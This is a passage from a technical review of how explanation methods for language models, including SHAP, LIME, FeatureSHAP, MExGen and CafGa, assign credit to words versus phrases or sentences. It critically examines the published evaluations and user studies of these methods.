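A display could instead combine the filler words into one figure, such as "articles and punctuation: 18% of the credit", the share explanation B gives to "a". A reader who saw a high figure would know to replace some of those words and see whether the output changes. Neither of the two reading studies tested filtered heat maps, so we can only guess how people would respond to either display.

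### Does a larger unit remove the credit or absorb it?

Another remedy is to score phrases or sentences, so that an article has no score of its own. The analyst can do this by adding up the word scores, which leaves any wrong credit in the total. Or the analyst can remove whole units from the text and calculate new scores, which avoids running the model on fragments of a unit. With the invented model from earlier, the Shapley values depend on where the boundaries fall:

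| Units | Scores |
|---|---|
| "not", "bad", "the" | 0.6, −0.15, −0.05 |
| "not bad", "the" | 0.4, 0 |
| "not", "the bad" | 0.65, −0.25 |

Joining "not" and "bad" removes the credit for "the", as we saw earlier, but joining "the" and "bad" makes their combined score more negative and hides the contribution of "the" from the reader. The pair gets −0.25, whereas the two separate scores add up to −0.20.

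In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) tried both ways of scoring sentences on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They ran SHAP ten times on each text and compared the top 25% of words or sentences across runs. Scoring whole sentences directly made the runs agree better than scoring words did in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 12 to 67 percentage points. When they added up word scores instead, the sentence rankings often varied more than the word rankings. The improvement therefore came from having fewer units to score. With their sampling budget, SHAP could try every subset of sentences in a text of up to 11 sentences, so texts that short needed no random sampling.

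Zafar and colleagues also repeated the test of resetting a trained model's classifier. With BERT on film reviews, the top sentences before and after the reset had no overlap in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for the top words. They take this as evidence that sentence scores are more robust, but much of the gap could come from the small number of sentences. Two independent random picks of two sentences from the same ten-sentence review would have no overlap 62% of the time.

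*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of wrong credit. Its method, FeatureSHAP, divides a request for code into segments, such as the task description and each constraint, or divides code into statements, and estimates a Shapley value for each one. The researchers inserted an irrelevant segment, such as a sentence about zebras navigating caves, kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, and measured how much credit the insertion received.

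Across four models, two tasks and two kinds of insertion, FeatureSHAP gave the insertion between 0.9% and 4.9% of the credit on average. TokenSHAP scores individual tokens, and its scores for the tokens in the insertion added up to between 4.1% and 12.3%. FeatureSHAP had the lower figure in all 16 comparisons.

Their selection of cases favours FeatureSHAP, though. They kept only prompts where removing the whole insertion changes nothing, and FeatureSHAP calculates its scores partly from that same removal. TokenSHAP removes separate words and leaves a broken sentence about zebras, which might well change the output. In the researchers' comparison of computing requirements, FeatureSHAP tried only about seven altered prompts for each code request. If most of these were missing just one segment, the insertion was almost guaranteed a score near zero. The test supports rescoring whole units over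 adding up token scores, but it provides little evidence about an article such as "the" inside a segment that the model does use.

The number of units a method removes at once also matters. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which explains summaries and answers based on a long text. One version uses a variant of LIME that removes at most three units at a time, so the altered texts stay close to the original. The paper compares this version with the LIME in Captum, a software library that also lets users group tokens and choose baselines (*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, 2023). Both methods had the same units and the same number of model calls, so larger units can't explain why the MExGen version did clearly better on a removal test. It may have done better because it damaged the text less.

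### Who draws the boundaries?

MExGen scores sentences first, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. This saves model calls, but a word in a low-scoring sentence never gets its own score. Within a phrase, an article such as "the" shares the score of its neighbours. In the question-answering experiments, the method split the top sentence into single words, so articles there could still score too high. MExGen leaves out punctuation and prompt templates before scoring, but not stop words.

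For code requests, FeatureSHAP uses a language model to choose the segments. When Vitale and colleagues ran this step ten times on each request, the most common division appeared in 86% of runs on average, but in 20% for the least stable request. Different divisions can produce different scores, as they did for "not bad" and "the bad".

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose which pieces of text are scored as units. In its example, GPT-4o-mini does not recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Scoring whole sentences highlighted the two relevant ones. When the user separated out smaller units, such as the phrase "specialize in steak tartare", the explanation's score on a removal test improved from 0.77 to 0.96.

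Users who choose the segments can also redraw the boundaries until the explanation looks right. CafGa shows removal-test results to guard against this, and it counts the words removed rather than the segments, so padding a segment with filler words should count against it slightly. But those results depend on how the segments rank and can't show which words within a segment mattered. An auditor could instead put a suspicious "the" in its own segment and group the rest into natural phrases, which would give "the" a separate score while avoiding many of the broken fragments.

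### Do people do better with larger units?

Zafar and colleagues also asked people to guess the correct label of a text, either with its top-scoring 10% highlighted or with no highlighting. They collected 2,150 judgements on film reviews and 1,950 on whether Wikipedia articles had a promotional or neutral tone.

| Highlighting | Film reviews: accuracy | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: average time |
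|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 2,292 seconds |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 3,134 seconds |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 2,047 seconds |

The paper concludes that highlighting sentences works significantly better than highlighting words, but neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant after its correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03 and 0.10, against a threshold of 0.017). On film reviews, people did best with no highlighting.

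The other studies asked people for their opinions. Boyle and colleagues had ten people make explanations with CafGa, then asked four machine-learning experts to compare them with automatic ones from MExGen and PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for long texts. The experts found the human-made explanation most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%.

Opinions about faithfulness can differ from measurements of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners about explanations of summaries. Some scores came from the model's probabilities, and others from how similar its new summary was to the original. The practitioners judged the similarity scores more faithful by 57% to 35%, although the researchers had recommended the probabilities based on their removal tests. The practitioners also rated a LIME variant more faithful than a Shapley-based version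 that had done about equally well on those tests.

Vitale and colleagues surveyed 37 people, of whom 26 were PhD or master's students and seven worked in industry. Each rated six FeatureSHAP explanations, and the median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. The survey included no token-level explanations for comparison. It measured faithfulness by asking whether the darkest parts were the most important, which people could answer only by comparing the highlights with their own judgement. One participant worried that they might accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook the others.
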